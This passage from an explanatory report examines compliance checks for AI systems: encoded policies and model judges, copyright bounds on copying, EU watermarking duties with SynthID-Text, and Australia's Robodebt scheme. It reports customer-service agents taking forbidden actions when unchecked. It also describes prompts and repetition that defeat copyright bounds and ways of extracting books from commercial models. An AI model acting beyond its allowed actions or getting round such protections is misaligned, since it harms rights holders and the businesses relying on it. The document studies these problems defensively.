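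They tested the tool on 41 software engineers and graduate students. In the hardest task, participants were asked to compare two versions of a policy and list the files that had become inaccessible. The versions looked different but allowed the same access, so the right answer was "none". Only 16 participants (39 per cent) got this right when working from the code, compared with 38 (93 per cent) when using the summary.

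Everyone worked from the code first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers estimated that practice alone could have raised the number of correct answers to at most 28 or 29. The summary also directly reported the difference between the two policies, which nearly gave away the answer.

Cloud access policies are also simpler than law, because the set of accessible files can be described precisely. A similar summary of the shop's encoding might read "Refunds within 30 days, including final sales", and a manager would notice the mistake at once.

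### Encodings and model reviewers on the same cases

Having a language model review answers afterwards is easier to set up than formal checking because the policy doesn't have to be encoded. Besides Amazon's benchmark, a few studies compare the two approaches on the same cases.

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to turn a regulation into code and a checklist. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers the checklist questions for each case, and the code then determines whether there was a violation. This method was right 92.0 per cent of the time on questions about US telemarketing rules, compared with 90.7 per cent for GPT-5 answering directly. On questions about US tax law, it scored 82.7 per cent, compared with 78.8 for GPT-5 and 81.3 for the smaller GPT-5 mini. The scores varied between runs by about as much as these gaps, so the method had little or no advantage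 over a strong model. It helped the small model much more, since Qwen2.5-7B alone scored only 44.6 per cent on the telemarketing questions and 40.3 per cent on the tax questions.

Kim and colleagues also tested the system on 406 decisions by South Korea's privacy regulator, which are an independent record of legal correctness. The system found 80 per cent of the violations the regulator had identified, but its scores imply that more than half of the violations it reported were not in the decisions. Part of the problem may be how the system checks its own code. A language model grades each encoding and requests changes, for up to ten rounds. Extending this to 14 rounds made the results on the Korean cases much worse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the grading shows that the code is a well-formed procedure, but not that it preserves the meaning of the statute.

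An encoding can also be correct but incomplete. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules in Lean for simulated customer-service agents in retail, air travel and telecoms. The software checked every action, such as a refund or a change of booking, before it took effect. The agents carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbade without the check, and none with it. A model judge compared the conversations with the full written policies and flagged 9.7 per cent of conversations without the check and 5.6 per cent with it. Some flags are probably the judge's mistakes, but others may point to parts of the policies that nobody had encoded. The agents also completed slightly fewer tasks with the check, 68.9 per cent instead of 72.7.

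Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, gave an assistant three output checks based on HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. On 20 ordinary prompts, the violation rate fell from 2 per cent to zero, as scored by a model judge. Two per cent of 20 is less than one prompt, so we can conclude very little from this result.

Their attempt to extract rules from whole documents is more informative. A language model extracted 77 distinct rules from HIPAA's privacy rule, but only 31 could be tested by looking at what a system receives and produces. None of the 51 rules extracted from part of the EU's AI Act could be tested this way. For example, a chatbot's answer doesn't show whether required records were kept, so neither a solver nor a reviewer who sees only the answer can check that duty. The model also sometimes dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions, and confused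 "may", "should" and "shall".

### How accurate model reviewers are

Other studies of model reviewers don't use an encoded policy, so their results can't be compared directly with Amazon's 99.4 per cent. *COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on business scenarios that depend on several clauses of a contract, such as one that creates a duty and another that makes an exception to it. The models had to label each scenario as compliant, non-compliant or not covered by the clauses.

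The five models' accuracy ranged from 34 to 57 per cent. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 36 per cent, slightly more than the weakest model. The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to what leading models can do. Training on similar scenarios raised their accuracy to between 74 and 79 per cent. Language models wrote and screened the scenarios, and a legal expert who examined 50 of them agreed with 46 of the labels, so even a perfect reviewer might not score much above 90 per cent.

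A model reviewer may also be too lenient towards work from the same kind of model. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) had models write software under constraints such as a ban on a particular library. Measured compliance on the same task was 96.3 per cent when a model audited the code and 95.0 per cent when it was checked against fixed rules. Where the two checks disagreed, the model was more lenient in 29 cases and stricter in 11. Tang takes this as evidence that models overestimate compliance.

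However, the fixed rules also had bugs. They first flagged 73 failures in 1,482 checks, which matches the figure of 95.0 per cent. After Tang corrected several bugs, 47 failures remained, for a compliance rate of 96.8 per cent, slightly above the auditor's estimate. The apparent overestimate may therefore have come largely from errors in the fixed rules.

Studies that compare model judges with people give very different results. *EADC* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between a judge's scores and a human's on 36 answers to compliance questions, and their average scores were almost the same. In *PROBE* (2026), two people checked a judge's decisions about agents that had to follow four policies. For one policy, which the researchers classed as critical, none of the violations the judge reported was real. For another, only 18 per cent were. A judge may work well on one policy and badly on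 another, so a company needs people to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each policy.

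## Limiting copied text by a mathematical bound

A company can encode its refund policy because the policy is mostly a list of conditions, but US copyright law has no comparable list for deciding when one text copies too much of another. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit the probability that a model copies protected text. A developer could prove such a limit for a whole model without examining each output. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes such copying in practice, with researchers obtaining large amounts of protected text from four commercial models.

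### Access and similarity

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives the textbook rule that a work infringes if it is substantially similar to a protected work because its maker copied that work. The copyright owner usually proves copying by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are similar enough. Similarity alone isn't enough. In the US Supreme Court's example, two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other have not infringed.

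Whether two works are "substantially similar" is a matter of judgment. One test, from the federal appeals court for the western states, is whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar in "total concept and feel" (quoted in Cohen, 2025, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*). Even substantial copying may be lawful as fair use, a defence that can cover criticism, teaching and parody.

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) compare a generator with a "safe" model that had no access to the protected work, so they don't have to define similarity. If the safe model is extremely unlikely to write anything similar to a novel, and the generator is only slightly more likely to do so, then the generator is also extremely unlikely to copy the novel.

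Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the generator's probability of writing output *y* in response to prompt *x*, and safe*_C*(*y* | *x*) the probability under a model that never saw the protected work *C*. The generator is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt, every protected work and every output,

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe*_C*(*y* | *x*).

The value of *k* is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio. If *k* is 0, the generator may not make any output more likely than the safe model does, while a *k* of 10 lets it make an output up to about a thousand times more likely.

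Because the limit holds for each output, it also holds for any set of outputs. Whichever texts a judge considers substantially similar to the novel, the generator's chance of writing one of them is at most 2ᵏ times the safe model's, so nobody has to encode the legal standard.

### Taking the smaller of two probabilities

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two and train a model on each half. If a novel appears only in the first half, the second model is its safe model. To combine the two models, software takes the smaller of their probabilities for each possible output, then rescales these values so they sum to one.

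Suppose a prompt leads the first model to print a passage from the novel with probability 0.4:

| | Copied passage | Other text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained with the novel | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model trained without it | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.0001 | 0.6 |
| After dividing by their sum, 0.6001 | 0.00017 | 0.99983 |

The combined model prints the passage about once in 6,000 outputs. That is 1.67 times as often as the model that never saw the novel, so *k* for this prompt is log₂ 1.67, or 0.74 bits.

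The sum before renormalising, 0.6001 in this example, measures how much the two models' output probabilities overlap. The example treats all other text as a single output. Real models would also give different probabilities to each of the other possible texts, which would lower the sum and raise *k*. If the sum were 0.001, *k* could reach about 10 bits.

The protection fails if the passage is in both halves of the data, for instance because a fan site quotes it. If both models assign it a probability of 0.4, the combined model does too. For works that appear in up to *m* places, Vyas and colleagues divide the data into *m* + 1 parts, so that at least one part lacks the work. This still requires someone to find out how often each work appears.

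### From small images to long passages

Vyas and colleagues first tested the idea on images. They added many copies of two pictures to a standard collection of small photographs, then split the collection in half, with all the copies of one picture in each half. A model trained on the full collection reproduced both pictures. They then applied CP-*k*, a variant that draws an output from the full model and rejects it if that model was more than 2ᵏ times as likely to produce it as either of two models trained on one half each. With *k* set to 500 bits, CP-*k* rejected 3.5 per cent of images, and none of 2,000 images from the protected model was a copy.

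Even with a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, the bound keeps the probability of an exact copy negligible, because the researchers estimate that a model that had never seen a given picture would produce it exactly with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The estimate covers only exact copies. Many more images would be substantially similar to the original, and the experiment doesn't show how likely a safe model is to produce one of those.

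For text, the sum would have to include the probability of every possible text, so Vyas and colleagues combined the models one token at a time. With models of 350 million parameters, this slightly improved predictions and added an average of 0.228 bits per token to the bound, or about 228 bits over 1,000 tokens. The researchers argue that copying would still become exponentially less likely with length, because a safe model's probability for a text falls by about 3.2 bits per token. This assumes that most tokens are close to the average, which isn't true of a memorised passage, because one model gives each next word a probability near 1 and the other doesn't.

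Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) found in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* that combining models token by token lets long copied passages through. They trained two models on separate sets of 3,000 examples until each could reproduce its own set. Their alternative, CP-Fuse, tracks the probability each model assigns to the text written so far. When one model assigns a much higher probability than the other, CP-Fuse shifts weight to the other, so a passage that only one model has memorised soon becomes less likely to continue.

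The table gives the average length, in characters, of the longest 5 per cent of exact matches with the first set of examples. The last column comes from models trained separately on programming problems.

| Method | Python code | Mathematical abstracts | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on these examples | 1,470 | 1,398 | 43% |
| Same, told not to copy | 1,361 | 1,023 | 41% |
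| Blocking copied runs of ten tokens | 165 | 111 | 32% |
| Combining token by token | 273 | 342 | 45% |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 47% |
| Model trained on the other examples | 43 | 42 | 42% |

The last row shows how much text matches by coincidence, and CP-Fuse comes fairly close to that level without solving fewer problems. With the blocking method, outputs often got past the filter through added spaces or spelling mistakes, some of which broke the programs. *SCOPE* (2025) also notes that paraphrases and small edits can get past such filters.

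Abad and colleagues prove that CP-Fuse balances the two models, but they don't derive a fixed *k* that holds for every prompt. They were also able to ensure that the two sets of examples were separate, which is much harder with text from the web.

### Staying close to an openly licensed model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) needs only one safe model, trained on public-domain and openly licensed text. The software blends this model's probabilities with those of a stronger model and sets a budget for how far the whole output may depart from the safe model. Unused budget from one token carries over to later ones. If the prompt looks like the opening of a memorised book, the software reduces the budget at the start, because copying tends to begin early.

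Tests of Anchored Decoding measured copying with excerpts from 16 protected novels, and compared methods at settings that removed at least 75 per cent of the gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model, a fact-checking program found support for 53 per cent of the claims in biographies generated with Anchored Decoding, compared with 9 per cent for the safe model alone and 44 per cent for TokenSwap, the best competing method. TokenSwap, described in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025), takes the probabilities of a chosen set of common words from a small model. Anchored Decoding slowed generation by a factor of only about 1.1.

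Its budget limits the average departure from the safe model, so rare copying can stay within the budget. Suppose a generator behaves exactly like the safe model except that, one time in a hundred, it prints a passage that the safe model gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Its average departure is about 10 bits. He and colleagues also offer a version that limits the departure for every output, as the original definition can. That version preserved fluency better but was less factual.

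*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) analyses a simpler method, in which the safe model writes several drafts and any rule can be used to pick one. With 64 drafts, the chosen text is at most 64 times as likely to be a copy as a single draft, so *k* is log₂ 64, or 6 bits, however long the text is. In the paper's experiments, this method worked better than CP-*k* at the same bound. However, the chosen text can be no better than the safe model's best draft, and safe models are still weak.

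### Prompts that defeat the bound

A model can satisfy the definition of near access-freeness and still copy word for word, as Cohen proves with two deliberately artificial models. The first model stores each work in its training data under a summary of the work's ideas. If a user types a summary of a novel in that data, using none of the novel's wording, the model prints the novel with probability 1. A version trained without the novel has no such entry, so it writes ordinary text and gives the novel a probability of, say, 0.0001.

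The smaller probabilities are therefore 0.0001 for the novel and zero for everything else. Renormalising raises 0.0001 to 1. The theorem still holds, because *k* for this prompt is 13.3 bits and 2¹³·³ × 0.0001 is about 1. A bound that depends on the prompt can thus permit copying with probability 1.

A developer could fix *k* for all prompts and withhold any answer that exceeds it, but this limits each output separately. In Cohen's second proof, the safe model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the generator answers prompt number *j* with the *j*th binary digit of its training data. Each answer is at most twice as likely as it would be from the safe model, so *k* is 1. A user who asks for every digit still recovers all the data.

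Ordinary repetition also weakens the guarantee. With the probabilities in the first table, a user who repeats the prompt 10,000 times has an 81 per cent chance of getting the passage at least once, compared with 63 per cent from the safe model. If the user assembles a text from all these outputs, the bits allowed for each output add up, so 10,000 outputs at 0.74 bits each allow 7,400 bits.

Cohen also discusses an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who repeatedly prompted an image model with the original caption of a protected picture. The chance of getting an infringing image rose from 0.4 per cent for one output to 13.6 per cent for the best of many. The experiment used a modified version of the CP-*k* algorithm, so the algorithm's theorem doesn't directly apply, but Cohen considers the result strong evidence of a weakness.

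### What the law permits and the bound blocks

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that limits of this kind are both too strict and too lenient. Copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas or facts. A US court, for example, allowed the broadcaster CBS to draw heavily on Jay Robert Nash's theory about the fate of the gangster John Dillinger. If only Nash's books contain the theory, a safe model was trained without it, and the bound restricts how readily the generator can explain it, even in new words. Vyas and colleagues allow a few bits of influence, which is enough for a short fact but perhaps not for a detailed argument.

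The bound can also permit unlawful copying. Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could reproduce Goldsmith's protected expression. If a developer treated that model as the safe model, the generator could reproduce it too and stay within the bound. Cohen adds that even a licensed derivative can lead to unlicensed copying, so a collection of openly licensed material isn't automatically safe.

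A related difficulty may grow with the amount of training data. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) examines another proposed infringement test and finds that, in a large enough collection, no single work remains essential to an output. Removing one work from the data would then change the output little, even if the output closely resembled that work.

The definition has no counterpart to fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. The same sixty words may be lawful in a review and unlawful in a competing book, but the generator's probability of writing them does not show how the user will use them.

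Parody is especially hard to accommodate because it has to recall its target. The Supreme Court accepted in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* that 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use despite its borrowings. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that a developer can't solve the problem by training the safe model for that song on the song itself, because the generator must stay within the bound for every protected work. The safe models for other songs may not have been trained on this one, in which case they would give the parody a tiny probability and the generator would have to as well.

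Vyas and colleagues deliberately left out fair use, so their definition is stricter than the law. Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, but sees value in a condition strict enough to prevent infringement, even if it blocks some lawful text. That is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but less suitable for a newspaper's book reviewers, who need to quote. The Warhol example is a more serious problem, because the bound fails to prevent infringement there.

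### A clean room for the user

Cohen's alternative is based on the "clean room" used in reverse engineering, where engineers receive a description of what a product does but never see the product itself. Any resemblance between their version and the original therefore comes from independent work. Cohen applies this idea to everything a user does with a model, over any number of prompts.

A user is *β*-blameless if, for every work, their chance of producing something substantially similar to it would be at most *β* with a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A training method is (*κ*, *β*)-clean if every *β*-blameless user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model is at most *κ*. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who pastes in a novel and asks for a copy, because that user isn't blameless.

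Cohen proves that differential privacy can provide this guarantee. It adds randomness to training so that including or removing any one item changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, apart from a small allowance that the formula below ignores. The data must also be "golden", which means that no two items derive from the same protected work. If the data derive from *N* protected works, then

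*κ* = (*e*^*ε* × *N* + 1) × *β*.

With *ε* at 5 and 20,000 works, a user who would copy by accident one time in a billion has a risk of at most 0.3 per cent. For a user who would do so one time in a million, the formula gives a bound of about 3, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Cohen thinks a conscientious user might achieve either rate of accidental copying, but nobody, including the user, can check. In his own example, with 200,000 works, he states a 10 per cent risk for the one-in-a-million user, but the formula gives no guarantee in that case either.

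Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch. Building one with tens of thousands of items to adapt an existing model seems feasible but expensive. The guarantee would then cover only the new material, not what the model had memorised in its original training.

### What a developer could tell a court

If the combined model printed the passage and the novelist sued, the developer could show that, for that prompt, the model was at most 1.67 times as likely to print it as a model trained without the novel. The theorem assumes that the second half of the data contained no trace of the novel, so the developer would need training records to prove that. The bound would be evidence of care, which might reduce the damages because US courts can award more for wilful infringement, but infringement doesn't require intent.

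The theorem would not help the developer answer the novelist's main claim. The court can compare the passage with her book, and the developer had access to the book because it was in the first half of the data. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) that someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from another source. Cohen agrees that the intended defence fails, and thinks any protection the bound offers comes from making similar outputs rare.

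The developer might still argue that the match was a coincidence. At 0.74 bits, the safe model's probability of producing the passage is 60 per cent of the combined model's, so the passage would arguably have been likely to appear anyway. At 500 bits, that percentage could be practically zero. Even at 0.74 bits, the argument is weak for a long passage, because a model that had never been trained on it would almost never write it by chance. A judge who saw several pages of the novel in the output could more reasonably conclude that a copy had accidentally been included in the second half of the data.

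Vyas et al. leave open how far courts will accept their approach, and He et al. warn against drawing any legal conclusion from theirs. Cohen suggests that a developer who uses private training and golden data should compensate users whenever a copied work turns out to appear too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify about how often the work appears, so the court would not have to reconstruct what the user had typed.

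## Machine-readable marks required by AI law

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. This is a technical requirement for outputs, but no law requires developers to prove a bound on copying.

Suppose a news website has a chatbot write a report about a flood. The chatbot's provider must put a mark in the text that software can detect. DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes this marking from labelling, which is a visible notice telling people that a machine made the content. The website must label the report unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, but the provider must mark the text in either case.

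### Exceptions and qualifying words

Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, as well as some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. A chatbot that corrects a reporter's commas is probably exempt, but one that turns her notes into an article is not. Whether the exemption applies is less clear if she asks a chatbot to tighten a draft and it replaces a third of her sentences.

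The Act requires the marking method to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Roughly, effective means that a detector can find the mark in the flood report, robust means that it still can after ordinary handling, reliable means that it doesn't flag articles that people wrote, and interoperable means that other companies' tools can work with the mark. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these criteria. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, no existing technique meets all four.

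### The dates and the code of practice

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later but kept this date. It gave systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt.

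The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. A voluntary code of practice does, and according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, six independent experts led the drafting and the code came out on 10 June 2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, describes its measures in detail. The main ones depend on the type of content:

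| Content | What a signatory must apply |
| --- | --- |
| Audio, images, video, and text inside a file that can carry metadata | signed metadata and a hidden watermark |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens | a hidden watermark |
| Shorter free-form text | nothing |

Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally for free, and delete whatever people submit for checking. Detection is less reliable for free-form text, so they may restrict the detector for such text to verified experts. An ordinary reader of the flood report might then be unable to check it.

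Companies that sign the code can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, because the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate. According to a recital in the amending regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity, although PPC Land writes that signatories could obtain a "presumption of compliance". About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. A breach of the duty can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

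### Hiding a mark in the choice of words

A mark in plain text has to be stored in the words themselves. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text embeds one. Like a grammar mask, SynthID-Text acts when the software selects each token, but it doesn't forbid any tokens.

Suppose the chatbot has written "Heavy rain left the main road", and the model considers four words:

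| Next word | Probability | Secret score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| closed | 0.35 | 0 |
| flooded | 0.30 | 1 |
| impassable | 0.20 | 1 |
| underwater | 0.15 | 0 |

The software computes the scores from a secret key and the four preceding tokens, so "closed" may well score 1 after a different phrase. The scores look random to anyone without the key. The software then runs a small tournament, drawing two words according to the model's probabilities and keeping the one with the higher score, or choosing at random if they tie.

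Half the probability lies on words that score 1. The winner scores 0 only if both drawn words score 0, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so it scores 1 three times in four. In text written without the key, a word scores 1 half the time.

A detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recomputes every score and averages them. Over 200 tokens of unmarked text, the average should be close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. If every step resembled the example, the marked text would average 0.75, about seven standard deviations above chance, which a human writer would almost never reach by accident.

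The full system runs several rounds, each with new scores. With three rounds, eight draws become four, then two, then one. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take over a billion draws per token, but software can calculate the effect on the probabilities directly. Later rounds add less evidence because the surviving candidates are increasingly alike. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a version of the detector that gives those rounds less weight.

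### Why the wording stays natural

A tournament that favours some words might be expected to distort the text, as masking can. For one key and one phrase it does change the odds, but the changes cancel out over all the scores the key could have produced. Suppose the only candidates are "closed", with probability 0.6, and "shut", with 0.4. The four possible pairs of scores are equally likely:

| Score of "closed" | Score of "shut" | Chance that "closed" wins |
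| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 |

The average is 0.60, exactly the model's own probability. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that the two are equal for any number of candidates and rounds, as long as each match has two competitors. More competitors per match make the mark stronger but shift the probabilities.

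The guarantee holds on average, but a provider reuses the same key, so answers to a repeated question vary less than they would without the mark. Within one answer, the software skips the tournament if the same four tokens have already appeared, because favouring the same next word each time could trap the text in a loop.

### When the next word is nearly certain

The tournament can leave a mark only if it has a choice. Let *c* be the chance that both draws produce the same token. When they do, the winner scores 1 half the time, as in unmarked text. When they differ, at least one of them scores 1 three times in four. Averaged over the scores a key could assign, the chance that the winner scores 1 is

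*c*/2 + 3(1 − *c*)/4 = 1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4.

For the four words about the road, *c* is 0.275 and the result is 0.68, a little below 0.75 because the key will not always split the probability evenly. Two hundred such tokens would still average about five standard deviations above chance.

Now suppose a user asks the chatbot for the opening articles of a constitution. The model has memorised the text, so it gives the correct next token a probability of 0.98 at each step. Then *c* is about 0.96, and the winner scores 1 only 51 per cent of the time. Over 200 tokens, the average would be about 0.3 standard deviations above chance, which is too small to be useful as evidence. With one round, it would take about 125,000 tokens of such text to reach seven standard deviations, and further rounds help little when nearly all the candidates are the same word.

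Software that fills in a form under a strict grammar has the same problem wherever the mask permits only one token. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) proposes varying the number of rounds according to how predictable the grammatical context is. This concentrates the rounds where the model has a choice of tokens, but it doesn't help where only one token is possible.

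### Twenty million answers

Google tested SynthID-Text on users of its Gemini chatbot by sending a random share of queries to a model that marked its text and an equal number to the same model without the mark. Across about 20 million responses, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up was 0.01 percentage points higher with the mark, and the thumbs-down share was 0.02 points lower, differences that chance could easily explain. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers that Gemma 7B, an openly available Google model, gave to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other measures. Using thirty rounds to mark the text slowed that model by 0.57 per cent.

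The live Gemini trial is strong evidence that the mark does no harm that users notice. The trial did not measure how often a detector would find the mark in ordinary Gemini conversations, although detection is closer to what Article 50(2) requires. Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on smaller public models, where it improved with the length of the text. They acknowledge that editing can weaken the mark.

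In most of their detection results, the detector is set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. An editor who checked 10,000 articles by human reporters at that setting would wrongly suspect about 100 of them. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, stresses that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. Its evaluation counts standard deviations, as in the calculation above, instead of using SynthID-Text's trained detector, whose results depend on its training texts. A court or regulator can check the resulting false-positive rate by arithmetic.

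An outside test also showed that watermark coverage can be patchy. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a way to look for a watermark by querying a model repeatedly, without needing the key. The test readily detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B but did not detect it in text from Gemini 1.5 Flash's developer interface. This matched Google DeepMind's account that it had deployed the watermark on Gemini's website and app. A company that builds its own chatbot on an unmarked interface is normally the provider under the Act, so it has to add a mark itself or find a supplier that does.

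### Signing a file instead

If the news website also generates a picture of the flood, the provider can attach a signed statement to the file. The provider's software records that the image is AI-generated, computes a short fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If even one pixel has changed since the signing, the fingerprint no longer matches.

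The code of practice requires such metadata to be digitally signed, time-stamped where possible, and tamper-evident. It names no product, but IPTC concludes that only C2PA, an open standard for recording where media came from, meets these requirements.

A valid signature gives a definite answer, whereas the tournament gives a probability. It works regardless of the content's length or predictability, and checking it doesn't require a secret. But the statement is attached to a file, and an answer in a chat window has no file. A missing signature also doesn't show who or what made a picture, so the code requires a watermark in the image as well.

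### China and California

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both visible and hidden labels. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata. It marks the content as AI-generated and includes the provider and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Most of these requirements are easy to turn into a schema.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, which is the hardest to mark. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that gives their name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. This duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, as in the EU. Providers must also offer a free detection tool.

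### A mark on every output, and a mark that works

A provider can fully automate part of the EU duty. Its software can block the release of any image without a valid signature, and run the watermarking tournament on text at every step where the design allows it. The signature makes an image detectable as generated when it leaves the provider. Running the tournament guarantees only that the software applied the procedure, and some text, such as the recited constitution, would still come out with no usable mark.

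The provider could test each text with its own detector and regenerate any that scored too low. That might help with the flood report, but it wouldn't help with the constitution, because a correct second attempt would have the same words.

The code's 200-token threshold turns part of the standard into a rule that fits some cases badly. The provider must watermark a 300-token recitation even though no detector will find the mark. It may leave an inventive 150-token paragraph unmarked, although a single round at three in four would put that paragraph six standard deviations above chance. The European Commission expects to review the code at least every two years, so the threshold may change.

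Interoperability between detectors is still mostly at the planning stage. Only someone with a provider's key can test for its watermark, so an editor who suspects that an article is AI-generated may have to check with every provider. If she used 50 detectors, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an article written by a human would have a 39 per cent chance of being flagged by at least one. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a way to connect their detectors, such as a shared service or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. Google says that it is working with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others to spread the use of SynthID, according to PPC Land. A shared detector would save the editor from checking with each provider, but its operators would still have to keep the combined error rate low.

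Regulators also have to decide how many misses and false alarms are acceptable, and whether a provider that marks text poorly could feasibly have done better. The code of practice leaves these judgments to them, although, unlike the derivatives industry's reporting code, it has their approval as a way to comply. The European Union's amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model will usually answer to a national authority, which may judge the same watermark differently.

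## Benefit systems that enforced an unlawful result

Benefits software can work exactly as intended and still apply an unlawful rule to everyone, as happened in Australia and the United Kingdom. This can do more harm than a failed watermark, which leaves some text unmarked.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, to find people who had been overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of its findings.

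### How a year's pay became a debt

By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight, but employers reported a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. If this average was too high for the benefit a person had received, and they had not explained the difference, the system raised a debt.

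This method assumes steady earnings. Students were one group it suited badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out. Suppose a student receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits from July to December and correctly reports that she has no income. In January she starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, and by the end of June she has earned A$26,000. Suppose also that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.)

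| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$500 | none |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$500 | none claimed |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$50 | none claimed |

The system would claim back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights before she had a job, a total of A$5,850. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty would raise the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

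If her employer had reported that she worked from January to June, the software would have averaged her pay over those months only and found no debt. But employers were allowed to report just the financial year, so whether the software found a debt could depend on how a payroll clerk had filled in a form.

Averaging works for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight throughout exactly the period stated. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence of such steady pay. A programmer could have built in this condition by blocking every debt until an officer had recorded the evidence, but the predicted savings depended on keeping officers out of most cases.

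### Legal advice that never reached Cabinet

The scheme's designers had been warned that it might be unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, told two ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that no legislation was required. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income in the same way as before.

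Officials had compared the same two sets of records for years, but only to decide which cases to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipients and, where necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

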